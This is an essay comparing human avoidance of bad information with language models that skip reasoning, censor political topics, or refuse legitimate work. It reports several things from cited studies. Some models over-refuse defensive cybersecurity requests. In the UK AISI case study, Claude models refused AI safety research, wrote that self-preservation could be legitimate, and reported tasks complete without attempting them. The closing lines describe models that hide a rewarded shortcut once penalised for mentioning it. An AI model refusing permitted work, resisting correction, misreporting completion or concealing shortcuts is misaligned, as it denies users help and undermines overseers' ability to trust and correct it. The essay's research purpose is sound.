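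Other work shows that people economise in this way. In *Heuristic pruning of decision trees at low probabilities and probability discounting*, players steered a spaceship between planets and often skipped unlikely branches, whether or not those branches were painful. *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving* treats pruning as one of several shortcuts for problems too large to search completely. Both explanations can hold, since a habit can save effort overall and still be too rigid for the cases where it does harm. For a planner thinking about a dam, failure is both improbable and painful, so ordinary economy could look like an aversion in a test that uses only such cases.

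### Learning from a player that looks past losses

If people miss good routes because they stop at the loss, showing them a good route should help. Brinkmann and colleagues tried this with 177 people and 800 randomly generated versions of the game, each with eight moves and a large loss of 100 points. They arranged the players in chains of eight, and each player watched the previous player's solution before entering their own. For every version they ran one chain with only people and one with an algorithm as the second player.

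The researchers gave the algorithm the opposite pruning habit, with a γ of 0.05 after a large loss and 0.5 everywhere else, and tuned it to score about as well as a person would. It also copied the previous player whenever its own solution was worse. In the half of the versions where pruning after losses was a handicap, the person right after the algorithm scored about 31 points more than the person in the same place in an all-human chain. The next person gained about 13 points, which could be chance, and people later in the chain showed no benefit.

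How people copied helps explain why. They didn't know whether the solution they watched came from a person or an algorithm, but they copied about 17% fewer moves from the algorithm's solutions than from human solutions with equal scores. In the all-human chains, too, people copied less from solutions that contained more large losses. They could evidently follow a good route through a loss once they had seen it, but they were less inclined to adopt it and pass it on.

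People who rate a model's outputs for preference tuning may also undervalue plans that pass through a visible loss. If so, they could teach the model to avoid such plans without anyone penalising its reasoning. Brinkmann and colleagues did not test this, and a rater with plenty of time may judge differently from a player with 15 seconds to enter eight moves.

### What carries over to language models

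The structure of the error carries over. A planner stops at a certain kind of step and undervalues everything beyond it. The equation describes this error in any planner that searches ahead. The error does not depend on serotonin, or on the brain regions that *The Neural Basis of Aversive Pavlovian Guidance during Planning* (2017) looked for. It may not even require much distress in people. In Brinkmann and colleagues' experiment, a large loss cost a player one penny, and people were still reluctant to copy it.

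The cause would be different in a language model. A model might learn to avoid planning past distressing steps because its chain of thought was penalized for including them, and afterwards do so largely automatically. The human experiments show that a competent planner can have this kind of blind spot, but they offer no evidence that training produces one.

The dam example also differs from the game because the emergency officer can't refuse a flood the way a player can refuse a losing move, so pruning only stops the officer from preparing for it.

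The method may be more useful to AI researchers than the result. Huys and colleagues inferred pruning from choices alone, and the same approach could show whether a language model has stopped considering an option or has only stopped writing about it. A researcher could take two matched models, one with aversion training and one without, and give both the same map and payoffs in two wordings. One wording would describe the large loss as drowned residents and the other as parking fines. If γ were higher for the drownings only in the model with aversion training, that would point to a blind spot, even if neither model wrote down its reasoning. The map would have to be much larger than six boxes, since a current model could list all 256 sequences and never need to prune.

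## Studies of people who choose not to know

The players in the planning game knew every payoff but stopped thinking partway along a path. Some people avoid learning the possible outcomes in the first place, even when the information is free and useful. The most informative study of how this affects behavior followed people at risk of Huntington's disease. Those who had not taken the genetic test mostly behaved like people who were sure they did not carry the mutation.

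### When not knowing counts as avoidance

People usually lack information for reasons other than avoidance. The review *Information Avoidance* (Golman, Hagmann and Loewenstein, 2017) counts a case as active avoidance only if the person knows the information exists and would decline it even if it were free. Someone who skips an expensive medical test may just want to save money. In *Homo Ignorans*, Hertwig and Engel (2016) prefer the term "deliberate ignorance", defined as the conscious choice not to seek or use knowledge. This definition includes facts a person already has. Golman and colleagues also include these cases, since people can ignore a fact they have received, explain it away or let themselves forget it.

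The clearest evidence comes from people who pay to avoid information. Golman and colleagues describe an experiment by Ganguly and Tasoff, who offered participants tests for two incurable herpes viruses. A minority gave up $10 to avoid learning their result, but more did so for the virus that most participants considered more serious (16%) than for the other (5%).

### Four reasons to look away

The simplest motive for choosing not to know is fear of how the news will feel. People weigh this fear against how useful the news would be. In a study described in the same review, Yaniv, Benador and Sagi asked people whether they would want a genetic test for various conditions. Between 33% and 47% wanted the test when no treatment existed, and between 80% and 93% when one did. By that measure, most people in the emergency officer's place would want to know about the night-time flood, because moving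 the beds upstairs is a good remedy.

Surveys about the distant future find much higher rates of refusal. Gigerenzer and Garcia-Retamero surveyed more than 2,000 people in Germany and Spain, and in *Cassandra's Regret* they propose that people expect to regret knowing. According to Scientific American, 90% would not want to know when their partner would die or from what cause, and 87% would not want to know the date of their own death. These answers are hypothetical, and few of the respondents could have done much with the knowledge. The reluctance also extended beyond bad news. The British Psychological Society's *Heads in the sand* reports that three quarters preferred not to know the result of a football match they were watching. A refusal to know therefore does not by itself show that the subject is distressing.

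A second motive is to protect a belief or a decision. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues gave German managers a case about a firm that might relocate, with the same number of arguments on each side. Each manager decided alone, then joined a group of five that could request up to ten more arguments, five for and five against. Every group requested more arguments for its majority's view than against it, and the imbalance was largest in unanimous groups. Relocating a firm is not an especially distressing subject. The managers were avoiding arguments that might have shown they were wrong. This habit differs from avoiding the subject of death, but it can also ruin a plan.

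People also avoid facts that would oblige them to act. In an experiment by Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007), which Golman and colleagues summarise, one player chose between option A, which always paid that player 6, and option B, which always paid 5. In one version of the game, the other person got 1 if the player chose A and 5 if the player chose B. In the other version those payoffs were swapped, so A was better for both. Players did not know which version they were in, but they could find out privately at no cost, and only 56% did. More players took the selfish option in this game than when the experimenters showed everyone the payoffs from the start.

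This result has held up well. *Ignorance by choice*, by Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, combined 56 comparisons from experiments of this type, covering 33,603 decisions by 6,531 people. About 40% of participants avoided easily available information about how their choice would affect others, and altruistic behaviour fell by 15.6 percentage points. In a follow-up experiment, van der Weele found that players looked at this information more often when being generous cost them little, but not when the selfish choice did more damage to the other person.

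The last motive for avoiding information is strategic, in that people expect to do better without it. Huck, Szech and Wenner paid people either €1 or €0.10 for each tedious task and let some of them choose whether to learn their rate before starting. Nearly a third of those given the choice declined. They worked as well as people who knew they were on the high rate, and better than people who knew they were on the low one. Avoiding information can therefore improve performance, so researchers have to measure whether it does harm.

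### Planning a life without the test

Huntington's disease damages movement, thinking and mood, usually from early middle age, and people die about 20 years after it begins. A child of an affected parent has a 50% chance of inheriting the mutation, and everyone who inherits it eventually becomes ill. Since 1993 a blood test has shown for certain whether a person has the mutation. There is no cure, but the result matters for decisions about children, work and savings. Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey (2012), in *Limited Life Expectancy, Human Capital and Health Investments*, found that people with a shorter life expectancy because of the disease complete less education and job training.

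*Optimal Expectations and Limited Medical Testing* (Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey, 2013) used records of 1,001 people in the United States and Canada who were at risk for Huntington's disease and had not taken the genetic test when they enrolled. Researchers interviewed and examined them about every nine months for up to ten years. Only about 7% took the test during the study, and about 5% took it before showing any signs of the disease. The laboratory charge was $200 to $300, or perhaps twice that with counselling. Asked why they had not been tested, 20% called the cost an important reason and 60% said they preferred to live with uncertainty.

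At each visit, an examiner looked for signs of the disease, and participants estimated their own chance of carrying the mutation. The examiners did not share their assessments with the participants. Among people with few signs, the average estimate was about 40%, not far below the true figure of roughly 50%. As the signs became stronger and the true figure approached 100%, the average estimate rose only to a little over 50%. Among people the examiners considered certain to have the disease, 11% reported no chance of carrying the mutation.

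The researchers also asked about recent life events. The table compares three groups with people who knew from testing that they did not carry the mutation. Each figure is the percentage-point difference in the likelihood that a person reported the event in a given year, adjusted for age, sex and education. The middle group had signs that implied a risk above 90%.

| Event in the past year | Untested, no signs | Untested, strong signs | Sure they carry the mutation |
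|---|---|---|---|
| Pregnancy (own or partner's, under 40) | +6.2 | +6.0 | +20.0 |
| Retirement | −0.7 | +3.2 | +5.8 |
| Major financial change | +0.2 | +1.2 | +15.8 |
| Change in recreation | −4.8 | +1.0 | +11.7 |
| These and divorce, combined | −0.6 | +1.9 | +10.2 |

People who were sure they carried the mutation made quite different choices. They retired earlier and rearranged their finances. They were also more likely to have children, perhaps because they had less time to do so, but the pregnancy figures come from a very small sample. They were not measurably more likely to start a new job, so the study cannot show whether uncertainty affected that decision.

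The untested people behaved almost exactly like those who knew they were free of the mutation, and for the most part they had not hedged against having it. If people changed their plans in proportion to their risk, the combined figure would be about +5 for someone at 50% risk and more than +9 for someone above 90%. The actual figures were −0.6 and +1.9, and neither is distinguishable from zero. In the group with strong signs, only retirement changed noticeably.

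### How much of this is avoidance?

Planning for the good case can be sensible even at high risk. Retiring early is a mistake for someone without the mutation, and continuing to work is a mistake for someone with it. A person at 90% risk should still keep working if retiring early by mistake is at least nine times as bad as working by mistake, since 0.1 × 9 = 0.9 × 1. Oster and colleagues doubted that the two mistakes were so unequal. They asked 300 members of the public whether they would rather retire too early or too late, and the answers split evenly. On having children, the split was 57 to 43. This only weakly supports their doubt, because the survey did not measure how strongly people felt and few respondents would have faced Huntington's disease. But unequal mistakes would not explain why people who had not been tested also underestimated their risk.

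A more serious objection is that Huntington's disease attacks brain regions people need to recognise their own impairments, as Klinowski and Paulsen (2013) point out in *Impaired awareness in Huntington disease*. In studies they review, patients underestimated their own difficulties but judged other people's accurately. One team followed people who had not avoided the test and knew they carried the mutation. Half of those who developed visible symptoms did not notice them at first. Klinowski and Paulsen also note that in the 2013 data, the share of people reporting no risk was highest among those with the most visible symptoms. That is hard to explain by wishful thinking alone, since a comforting belief should become harder to hold as symptoms multiply.

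The most striking figures, from people with strong signs, are therefore the least reliable evidence of avoidance. The objection is weaker for people without signs, because about half or more of them did not carry the mutation. They also planned as if they did not have it. Breast cancer offers a partial check, because it does not impair awareness in this way. Oster and colleagues cite studies in which women had more cancer screening after a genetic test found a high-risk mutation, but the same amount as before after a reassuring result. This suggests that the women had already been acting as if they did not have a high-risk mutation. Oster and colleagues call this evidence far from conclusive.

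The pattern of testing also suggests that people avoided the test for emotional reasons. In another group of patients, 75% of untested patients who had noticed symptoms went on to take the test for confirmation. They had less to learn from it by then, but also less hope to lose. Oster and colleagues favour Brunnermeier and Parker's explanation that people accept some bad decisions in exchange for pleasant expectations.

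People chose for themselves whether to take the test, so those who took it may have differed from the others to begin with. Still, this is rare evidence on whether missing bad news changes people's plans, the last step in the chain.

### Investors who look away from losses

Financial records cover far more people and show avoidance day by day. In *The ostrich effect*, Karlsson, Loewenstein and Seppi (2009) found that Scandinavian and American investors checked their portfolios more often when markets were rising than when they were flat or falling. In *Financial Attention*, Sicherman, Loewenstein and colleagues (2015) examined daily logins in 2007 and 2008, a period that included a financial crisis, and found that they fell by 9.5% after market declines. Investors who logged in less after declines in 2007 tended to do so again in 2008, which suggests a stable habit.

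Investors who held only bonds serve as a comparison group in these records, much like the film-shoot version of the evacuation task, which kept everything except the distressing subject. They looked at their accounts *more* when the stock market fell, so the drop in logins among shareholders can't just be a general loss of interest in finance during bad weeks. Repeat logins at weekends support this conclusion. The preference for looking after gains was even stronger in these logins, although markets are closed and a second look reveals nothing new. Quispe–Torreblanca, Gathergood and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Utility*, likewise found that investors pay disproportionate attention to good news about their stocks that they already know. This affects their trading by changing how often they log in. According to *The Ostrich in Us*, people also check ordinary bank accounts more when they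 have more cash and less when they have more consumer debt.

But Sicherman and colleagues found that investors who avoided their accounts in falling markets also traded less at those times, and suggest that this may have protected them from selling in a panic. Whether avoidance harms a plan depends on what the person would have done with the information. The officer below the dam would have moved the beds, while a nervous investor might have sold when prices were lowest.

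### Pushing away a thought that is already there

A person who refuses a test lacks a fact, whereas a language model with a trained aversion may have all the facts in its prompt and still fail to reason about them. The closer human parallel is therefore suppressing a thought. In *Paradoxical Effects of Thought Suppression* (1987), Wegner, Schneider and colleagues asked students to say their thoughts aloud for five minutes while trying not to think of a white bear, and to ring a bell whenever they failed. The students rang it repeatedly. When they were later free to think of the bear, they thought of it more than students who had been free to from the start. A meta-analysis by Abramowitz, Tolin and Street (2001) found that this rebound was small to moderate on average.

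With practice, people seem able to suppress thoughts without a rebound. Mamat and Anderson (2023), in *Improving Mental Health by Training the Suppression of Unwanted Thoughts*, trained 120 adults in 16 countries over three days. Some practised blocking thoughts about future events they feared, and others practised on neutral events. The suppressed fears did not rebound, and participants remembered them less well and found them less vivid and less frightening. Participants also reported less anxiety and depression after the training, and their depression was still lower three months later.

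This is the nearest human counterpart to a trained aversion, because people practised stopping thoughts about a particular subject and those thoughts became weaker. That helps someone whose worry is useless, but it could harm someone whose worry contains a reminder to do something, such as moving the beds. The study measured memory and mental health, not how well people prepared for the events they feared, so it doesn't show whether the practice affected their planning.

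People can also forget selectively without any training. Golman and colleagues describe experiments by Shu and Gino in which people who had cheated on a task recalled fewer items from a moral code they had read, even when the researchers paid them to remember accurately.

### Do people discount bad news?

People may give bad news too little weight even when they keep it in mind. In *How Unrealistic Optimism Is Maintained in the Face of Reality*, Sharot, Korn and Dolan (2011) asked people to estimate their own chances of misfortunes such as Alzheimer's disease or robbery, then showed them the average risk and asked again. People changed their estimates more when the average risk was lower than their own estimate than when it was higher.

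Shah, Harris and colleagues (2016), in *A Pessimistic View of Optimistic Belief Updating*, argue that the method can produce this result even when people are not optimistic. Suppose a non-smoker thinks the average risk of a lung disease is 10% and puts their own at 3%. They then learn that the average is 6%. This is good news, because the disease is rarer than they thought, so they should lower their own estimate. But the method counts it as bad news, because 6% is higher than 3%, and records a person who correctly lowers their estimate as ignoring a warning. Shah and colleagues also tested pleasant events and found a pattern that, interpreted the same way, would imply pessimism. Garrett and Sharot (2017) replied that the bias remains after correcting for these problems.

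Other experiments avoid the non-smoker's problem by using news that is clearly good or bad. Golman and colleagues describe one by Peysakhovich and Karmarkar, in which people said how much they would pay for a gamble that they would win by drawing a red ball from an urn of 100. People offered more after learning that the urn held more red balls than the stated minimum, but did not offer less, as they should have, after learning that it held fewer than the stated maximum. In a study by Eil and Rao, people raised their opinion of their own intelligence or looks after good feedback, but did not lower it as much after bad feedback.

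But "bad news" in these studies doesn't always mean distressing news. Sunstein and colleagues gave people new forecasts of global warming, and those who believed strongly in climate change adjusted their estimates more when the forecast was worse. The worse forecast was grim for the planet but confirmed what they already thought. Uneven updating seems real in some settings, but protecting a belief explains part of it, and the evidence does not support a general rule that people discount whatever is upsetting.

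### Why the comparison with models is limited

People who avoid information because of how it would make them feel or what it would oblige them to do can change their minds when it becomes more useful. Interest in a genetic test roughly doubled when a treatment existed, and people at risk of Huntington's disease were more likely to take the test after new signs appeared. An avoidance habit that a model learned from training rewards may not adjust when the information becomes more useful. The habit may also be easier to remove, since a model that expects no distress has no other reason to keep avoiding a subject once developers change the rewards.

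The harm also falls on different people. Someone who declines the Huntington's test plans less well but gets comfort in return, and Oster and colleagues argue that this exchange can be reasonable. An emergency officer who relies on a model with a blind spot gets only the worse plan. The person who declined the test also knows they are missing information, while the officer does not.

Of the four motives, escape from a duty has the most direct counterpart in refusal training. A player who learns that option A hurts someone feels bound to choose B, just as a model has learned to decline a request it recognises as dangerous. In principle, a model rewarded for being helpful could learn not to look closely at signs of danger. Its reasoning about harm would then have a gap that was not caused by an aversion to distressing content.

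Finding human-like avoidance in a released model would not show that post-training caused it. A base model learns from text by people who avoid checking their accounts, defend their decisions and hope for the best, so it may reproduce some of these habits before any refusal training or penalty.

The Huntington's study suggests what to look for. If a model behaves like the untested participants, its plan will closely resemble the one it writes when told that the dam cannot fail, rather than a weak compromise between planning for a dam that holds and planning for one that fails.

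## Released models that skip reasoning or refuse protective work

Some released language models skip reasoning on particular subjects. The clearest case is R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. It often answers without reasoning first when a question touches on politics that the Chinese government considers sensitive. Other models decline protective work, such as securing a computer network, because the request resembles an attack. Both behaviors can leave a plan incomplete, but only skipped reasoning can weaken the thinking behind it.

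### Empty reasoning on political questions

R1 normally writes its chain of thought between an opening and a closing marker, then answers. When it skips reasoning, it writes the closing marker immediately after the opening one. DeepSeek also released six smaller *distilled* models, which it made by training existing models on about 800,000 examples to pass on R1's abilities.

*Steering the CensorShip* tested three of the distilled models on 1,455 questions that others had collected as likely to offend the Chinese Communist Party. For comparison, it also used 513 harmful requests and 500 harmless ones. The table shows the percentage of prompts that produced an empty chain of thought. The last two columns split the empty cases on sensitive questions by whether the answer contained a refusal phrase.

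| Size of model (parameters) | Harmless | Harmful | Sensitive | Sensitive: empty and refused | Sensitive: empty but answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 3.0 | 2.0 | 59.8 | 24.8 | 35.0 |
| 7 billion | 2.4 | 5.1 | 75.3 | 31.5 | 43.8 |
| 32 billion | 1.6 | 2.9 | 74.8 | 41.6 | 33.2 |

The models refused between 7% and 26% of the harmful requests, and in more than 80% of those refusals they reasoned about the request first. When they refused political questions, they almost always did so without any reasoning. Since the harmful requests rarely led them to skip reasoning, the habit was not a general response to forbidden or grim content. These figures show that a released model can habitually skip reasoning about one kind of subject, but they don't show that distressing subjects trigger the habit.

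In at least a third of the sensitive cases, the model skipped its reasoning and still gave an answer, often in line with official Chinese policy. Counting only refusals would have missed these cases, and a user would have seen only a fluent answer.

*Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* covers a larger distilled model, which DeepSeek built from Meta's Llama-3.3-70B. The researchers examined 300 of its responses, half of them refusals, and found empty reasoning in 96% of the refusals. But only 60% of the responses with empty reasoning were refusals, which implies that about 96 of the 150 non-refusals also had empty reasoning. Some of those were short replies to harmless questions that needed little reasoning. Others were long statements of the official position.

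The same researchers then forced the model to leave its reasoning empty on 100 harmless questions, and it refused only three, including one about types of tea. An empty chain of thought therefore rarely causes a refusal by itself. More likely, the subject of the question triggers both the empty reasoning and the refusal.

### Stock answers from the full model

*R1dacted* (Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) examines 10,030 questions, mostly from Reddit and Twitter, that R1 censored and that three other models did not flag as harmful. On 97.3% of them, R1 skipped its reasoning and gave a stock answer favourable to China. It openly refused the other 2.7%. Asked about the historical background of Taiwan's independence movement, for example, R1 produced a paragraph in favour of reunification that contained almost no history.

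The researchers had kept only questions that R1 censored, so those percentages show how it censors but not how often. To measure how often, they wrote 30 new questions on each of 96 sensitive subjects. R1 censored every question on 66 of the subjects and more than 90% of the questions on 86 of them. The lowest rate was 20 out of 30, for the Great Leap Forward.

R1's censorship also depends on language. When Naseh and colleagues translated their 10,030 questions, R1 censored 99.6% of them in Chinese, 81% in Korean and 61% in Farsi. R1 could answer many of the same questions in detail under other conditions, so it often had the information it left out.

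The two studies report very different rates for the smaller models. Naseh and colleagues found that the distilled models censored at most 0.3% of the 10,030 questions, while *Steering the CensorShip* reports empty reasoning on 60% to 75% of its sensitive questions. Part of the gap comes from what each team counted. Naseh and colleagues looked for stock answers and refusals, so they did not count an empty chain of thought followed by an ordinary answer. The questions also differed. One of the two question sets used in *Steering the CensorShip* contains many requests for something harmful, and Naseh and colleagues found that o3-mini-high, an OpenAI model, censored about 83% of that set for this reason.

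How each team started the model's reply may matter even more. DeepSeek advises users to begin the reasoning with the opening marker and a line break to make the model reason. If only one team's software did this, the same model could look heavily censored in one study and almost uncensored in the other. Until someone runs both sets of questions in the same set-up, it is unclear how often ordinary users of the distilled models would see this behaviour.

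### Reasoning that does not reach the answer

Another audit, *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, found that R1 reasoned about sensitive subjects and then left them out of its answers. The researchers took 646 topics from an archive of articles that Chinese authorities had suppressed. In February and March 2025, they used DeepSeek's own online service to ask R1, in Chinese, to comment on each topic as a social issue in China.

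Twelve topics got no answer. For every other topic, the chain of thought contained at least one keyword from the prompt, but for 72 topics (11.1%) the answer contained none of them. This never happened with 20 comparison topics that did not concern China, such as wildfires on Maui. The topics tested included 103 on COVID-19 and public health, and 92 on disasters and other specific incidents, so the problem could reach subjects that emergency planners care about. The rate was highest for the legal system, politics and history, and zero for technology and the environment.

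To find out what else was missing, they gave R1's chain of thought to DeepSeek-V3, a general-purpose model, and compared its answer with R1's. For the 286 topics about particular events, the word "suggestion" appeared in V3's answer but not R1's 83 times, "improve" 59 times and "transparency" 52 times. People learning from a past disaster need this kind of material because it covers what went wrong and what to change.

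These measures are rough, however, because an answer can discuss a topic without repeating its keywords, and V3 would have chosen different words from R1 even if neither model censored anything. V3 also censors some political content, so it is an imperfect guide to what an uncensored answer would have contained.

The difference between the two failures matters for planning. Suppose a hospital manager asks R1 how a Chinese city handled the start of an epidemic and wants a plan based on the lessons. If R1 skips its reasoning, it never identifies that the city lost two weeks to late reporting, and the plan has no early-warning step. If R1 reasons first and then omits the delay from its answer, the plan still lacks that step, but the manager could find the analysis by reading the chain of thought.

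R1 shows both failures, which is odd, especially since both teams drew their topics from the same archive. Language can't explain it, because Naseh and colleagues found almost total censorship in Chinese too. DeepSeek's online service may have made R1 start reasoning, or R1 may treat a request for comment differently from a direct question. Either way, whether R1 skips its reasoning seems to depend on how someone runs it as well as on the topic.

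### Which training taught R1 to skip

Audits examine a finished model, so they can narrow down which part of its training produced a behavior but can't establish it. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* lists human rights, protests and the COVID-19 pandemic among the subjects that DeepSeek's 70-billion-parameter distilled model refused. Llama-3.3-70B, the model DeepSeek started from, refused none of these. That suggests DeepSeek's further training introduced the refusals, but that training also changed much else about the model.

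Naseh and colleagues found that V3, which contributed to R1's training, censored 13.4% of their 10,030 questions. R1 censored all of them because the team had chosen only questions that R1 censored, so the real difference between the two models is smaller than it looks.

A penalty on written reasoning is one possible cause of the skipped reasoning. According to *Steering the CensorShip*, one stage of DeepSeek's reinforcement learning for R1 assessed the whole response for safety, including the chain of thought. An empty chain of thought gives a judge nothing to object to. But a general safety penalty should also have produced empty reasoning on harmful requests, and the distilled models skipped reasoning on at most 5% of those.

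A simpler explanation is that the training data contained examples of political questions with no reasoning and an approved answer. Naseh and colleagues showed that very few such examples would be enough. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Alibaba on 1,000 examples of reasoning, then repeated the training with a few censored examples about Taiwan mixed in. With 30 censored examples, the model censored its answers to 95.5% of 200 new questions about Taiwan. With ten, it censored 82%, or 98.5% if all ten examples ended in the same refusal sentence.

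The habit also spread as the researchers added more Taiwan examples. The model censored more questions on other sensitive Chinese subjects and began to answer some biology, chemistry and physics questions without any reasoning, although its scores on standard mathematics and science tests changed little. This is close to the spillover that the blind-spot hypothesis predicts, and the experiment included a matched model without the 30 examples. But the researchers did not grade any plans, and they point out that an answer without reasoning isn't necessarily wrong. The experiment shows that such examples can create the habit, but it doesn't show that DeepSeek used them.

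Even a technical change after training can alter which subjects a model refuses. The American company Perplexity retrained R1 to remove its political censorship. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* reports that the full version of Perplexity's 70-billion-parameter model answered freely, but a compressed version refused ten groups of sensitive subjects. Compression stores each parameter less precisely to reduce computing costs. Perplexity had been serving the compressed version to its customers, and fixed the problem in April 2025. An audit's findings therefore apply to the exact version that the auditors tested.

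None of these teams measured forecasts. R1's stock answers would be useless to someone who wanted a probability, but it is unclear what R1 would do if a user insisted on a number. Researchers could ask R1 for the chances of similar events in China and elsewhere, such as a dam failure or a bank collapse, and compare its calibration on the two sets. If its calibration were worse for China only when the chain of thought was empty, that would link the skipped reasoning to worse forecasts.

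### Network defenders who sound like attackers

People who defend computer networks have to ask about attacks, because they study malicious software and test their own systems for weaknesses. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) examined 2,390 requests from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which teams of American students protect live systems against professional attackers. The models they studied were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B, all from 2024.

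The models refused 12.2% of the requests overall. Claude refused most often (19.5%), followed by GPT-4o (10.2%) and Llama (6.6%). The models refused 30.5% of requests that contained attack vocabulary such as "exploit" or "payload", 2.72 times the 11.2% rate for other requests. The task they refused most often was system hardening (closing the weak points in a computer's settings), at 43.8%. They refused 34.3% of requests to analyse malicious software, 22.7% of requests to assess vulnerabilities and 18.9% of requests to respond to incidents. They never refused to help read logs, the records of what has happened on a system.

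The models refused students more often when the students indicated that they had permission. They refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned the defending team, the competition or some other sign of authorisation, and 11.6% of the rest. Campbell and colleagues suggest that models have learned to distrust such statements because attackers often make them falsely. When the researchers removed the signs of authorisation and asked again, the refusal rate for these requests fell to 13.7%. However, they seem to have reworded only the requests that a model had refused, so some of the fall might have come from asking twice.

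The study's most striking figure is a 50% refusal rate for requests with both attack vocabulary and a stated authorisation. The published percentages imply that only about 120 of the 2,390 requests contained attack vocabulary and only about ten of those also mentioned authorisation, so the 50% figure could easily be due to chance. The 2.72 ratio is reasonably reliable.

All of the rates are probably too high, because the program that identified refusals searched for phrases such as "I can't help" and counted vague answers as well as flat refusals. When three of the researchers read 200 of the responses, they judged 35% to be refusals, while the program had flagged 50%. Also, not every refusal was clearly a mistake. For example, one student asked for a tool that would try default passwords on every web application on a network, and the request alone doesn't show whether the student is allowed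 to do this.

Attack words alone don't explain the refusals. Campbell and colleagues trained simple classifiers to predict which requests a model would refuse, and scored each by how often it ranked a refused request above an answered one, where guessing gives 0.5. A classifier that used only the presence of attack vocabulary or signs of authorisation scored 0.57, while one that used a numerical summary of the request's overall meaning scored 0.83. The models seem to have learned to treat a broad range of related meanings as dangerous, and much defensive work falls within that range.

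In theory, refusal training should produce this pattern. The more closely a protective task deals with an attack, the more it resembles one, which also explains why models refuse the tasks where refusal does the most damage.

### How refusals leave holes in a plan

Suppose a company asks an AI agent to handle a break-in. The agent has to find the intrusion in the logs, analyse the software the intruder left behind, and then harden the affected machines. If it gets its help from models like these, and refusals at the separate steps are independent, the chance of getting help with all three is

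*1.00 × 0.657 × 0.562 = 0.37*

The other 63% of plans would have at least one hole, though never in the first step. A typical incomplete plan would describe the break-in well but fail to explain how the intruder could get back in, or fail to block that route. If the same incidents tend to trigger both refusals, more plans would be complete, but no more than 56%. The true number of holes should be lower because of how the study counted refusals.

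The student defenders could see each refusal, so they could reword the request or do the work by hand. Campbell and colleagues warn that an agent might instead fail silently and report the job as finished. They did not test agents, but a British government study of newer models found something similar.

### Refusals of safety research

Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, tested four models for the UK AI Security Institute. Each model played a research assistant inside an AI company, with tasks such as producing training data or summarising experiments. Some tasks had ordinary aims, such as improving a model's mathematics, while others were safety research, such as making a model less likely to resist being shut down.

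Claude Sonnet 4.5 and an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 often refused the safety research. The older Claude Opus 4.1 refused much less often, and OpenAI's GPT-5 hardly ever refused. Souly and colleagues mainly looked for sabotage, meaning deliberately poor work, and found no confirmed case in any of the four models.

In many scenarios, the research would change the assistant itself, which tested whether models avoid tasks that threaten them. Such threats count as distressing content under the definition used here. Switching the subject to a different model made no overall difference to the refusal rate, which depended far more on the aim of the research. The two Claude models sometimes wrote that self-preservation could be legitimate, or that an AI system should not be involved in its own training without human approval. They had evidently thought about the task and objected to it, rather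 than failing to think about it.

Reasoning before answering slightly reduced refusals by the early Opus 4.5. In some chains of thought, it first considered refusing, then decided it was overthinking and did the work. Reasoning did not reduce Sonnet 4.5's refusals.

When the models worked without a user, they had a tool for reporting that a task was complete. Sonnet 4.5 and the early Opus 4.5 often used it without having attempted the task. The researchers describe no separate tool for declining a task, so reporting completion may sometimes have been the models' only way to stop. The models sometimes did the task after two or three automatic messages told them to continue.

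The tests were partly artificial, because another AI model played the user and wrote the results of the assistant's actions. In most scenarios this model had been told to look for misbehaviour, and it sometimes made harmless tasks sound more suspicious. But the researchers also ran into refusals in their own work. Sonnet 4.5 declined to help format descriptions of the test scenarios. It also declined to edit transcripts so that the models in them would say they were in real use. It agreed to the edits only after a researcher added a file explaining why the work mattered, while the early Opus 4.5 still refused.

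### A conversation about "learned incapacity"

*State-Dependent Refusal and Learned Incapacity in RLHF-Aligned Language Models* (Lee, 2025) proposes the name *learned incapacity* for this kind of selective refusal. The term is adapted from *learned helplessness*, the finding that animals and people who have repeatedly failed to escape something unpleasant may stop trying even when escape is possible. In learned incapacity, a model can do a kind of task but says it can't when the subject is sensitive, because training has discouraged it from trying.

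The evidence is a single 86-turn conversation in Korean between Lee and an unnamed commercial model. The model analysed other companies' strategies and the Korean market for recruitment software. When Lee asked for similar judgements about its own developer, the model said it lacked internal documents or a basis for judging, though it had not needed internal documents for the other companies. Most answers in the first 30 or so turns were normal, and refusals and remarks about the model's own role became more common later.

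The comparison is sensible because it changes the subject while keeping the kind of task roughly the same. But Lee chose the conversation because it showed the pattern, was the only person to label the turns, and deliberately pressed the model by pointing out contradictions and demanding explanations. The sensitive questions also came later, so the effect of the subject can't be separated from the effect of a long argument. At one point the model conceded that its behaviour looked inconsistent, but models often agree with a persistent user, and a model's account of its own training is weak evidence anyway.

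The paper also includes a mathematical model in which the balance between pressure to refuse and ability to answer drifts over the conversation. The model fits 86 values, one per turn, to 86 labels, so a good fit was almost guaranteed. Lee accepts that the study doesn't show what causes the pattern or how common it is. The study is best read as a hypothesis about a company's reputation rather than about harm or loss.

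### How newer models compare

Newer models refuse more often in some tests, while in others refusals have become rare. In the British study, the newer Claude models refused more safety research than the older one. In *ARMOR 2025* (2026), a set of questions about military rules, Qwen 3 Next 80B, a Chinese model, refused nine questions (1.7%), and Claude 4.5 Haiku refused six (1.1%). These refusals tended to be on the questions with the gravest consequences, such as when soldiers may use force and how they must treat detainees. A planner could therefore get no help with the most important decision from a model that answers about 99% of questions.

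The most recent evidence comes from *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (November 2026), which tested current Claude, GPT, Kimi, Gemini and Grok models on requests for experiments that raise questions about the welfare of AI systems. Its researchers rated how much a refusal would set back safety research in each case. In the two cases they rated highest, four of the five models never refused or removed the core of the experiment, and Kimi did so less than 1% of the time.

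In other cases, the stated purpose changed refusal rates substantially, and this time in the expected direction. When the user said that an experiment was *not* for research, Claude's refusal rate rose from 15–17% to 51%, and Kimi's rose from 13–18% to 55%. The student defenders, by contrast, had met more refusals after they gave a legitimate reason. Models may have become better at weighing a stated purpose, but denying a research purpose is different from claiming a legitimate one, and the tasks had little in common. Strong aversions to particular requests also persist, as when Claude declined every request in a setting called Introspection Suppression.

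## Training runs that penalised written reasoning

In the training runs that tested this most directly, models penalised for writing about a shortcut mostly kept taking it and stopped mentioning it. But performance fell in one run, and the shortcuts earned a reward, whereas thinking about a flood often does not.

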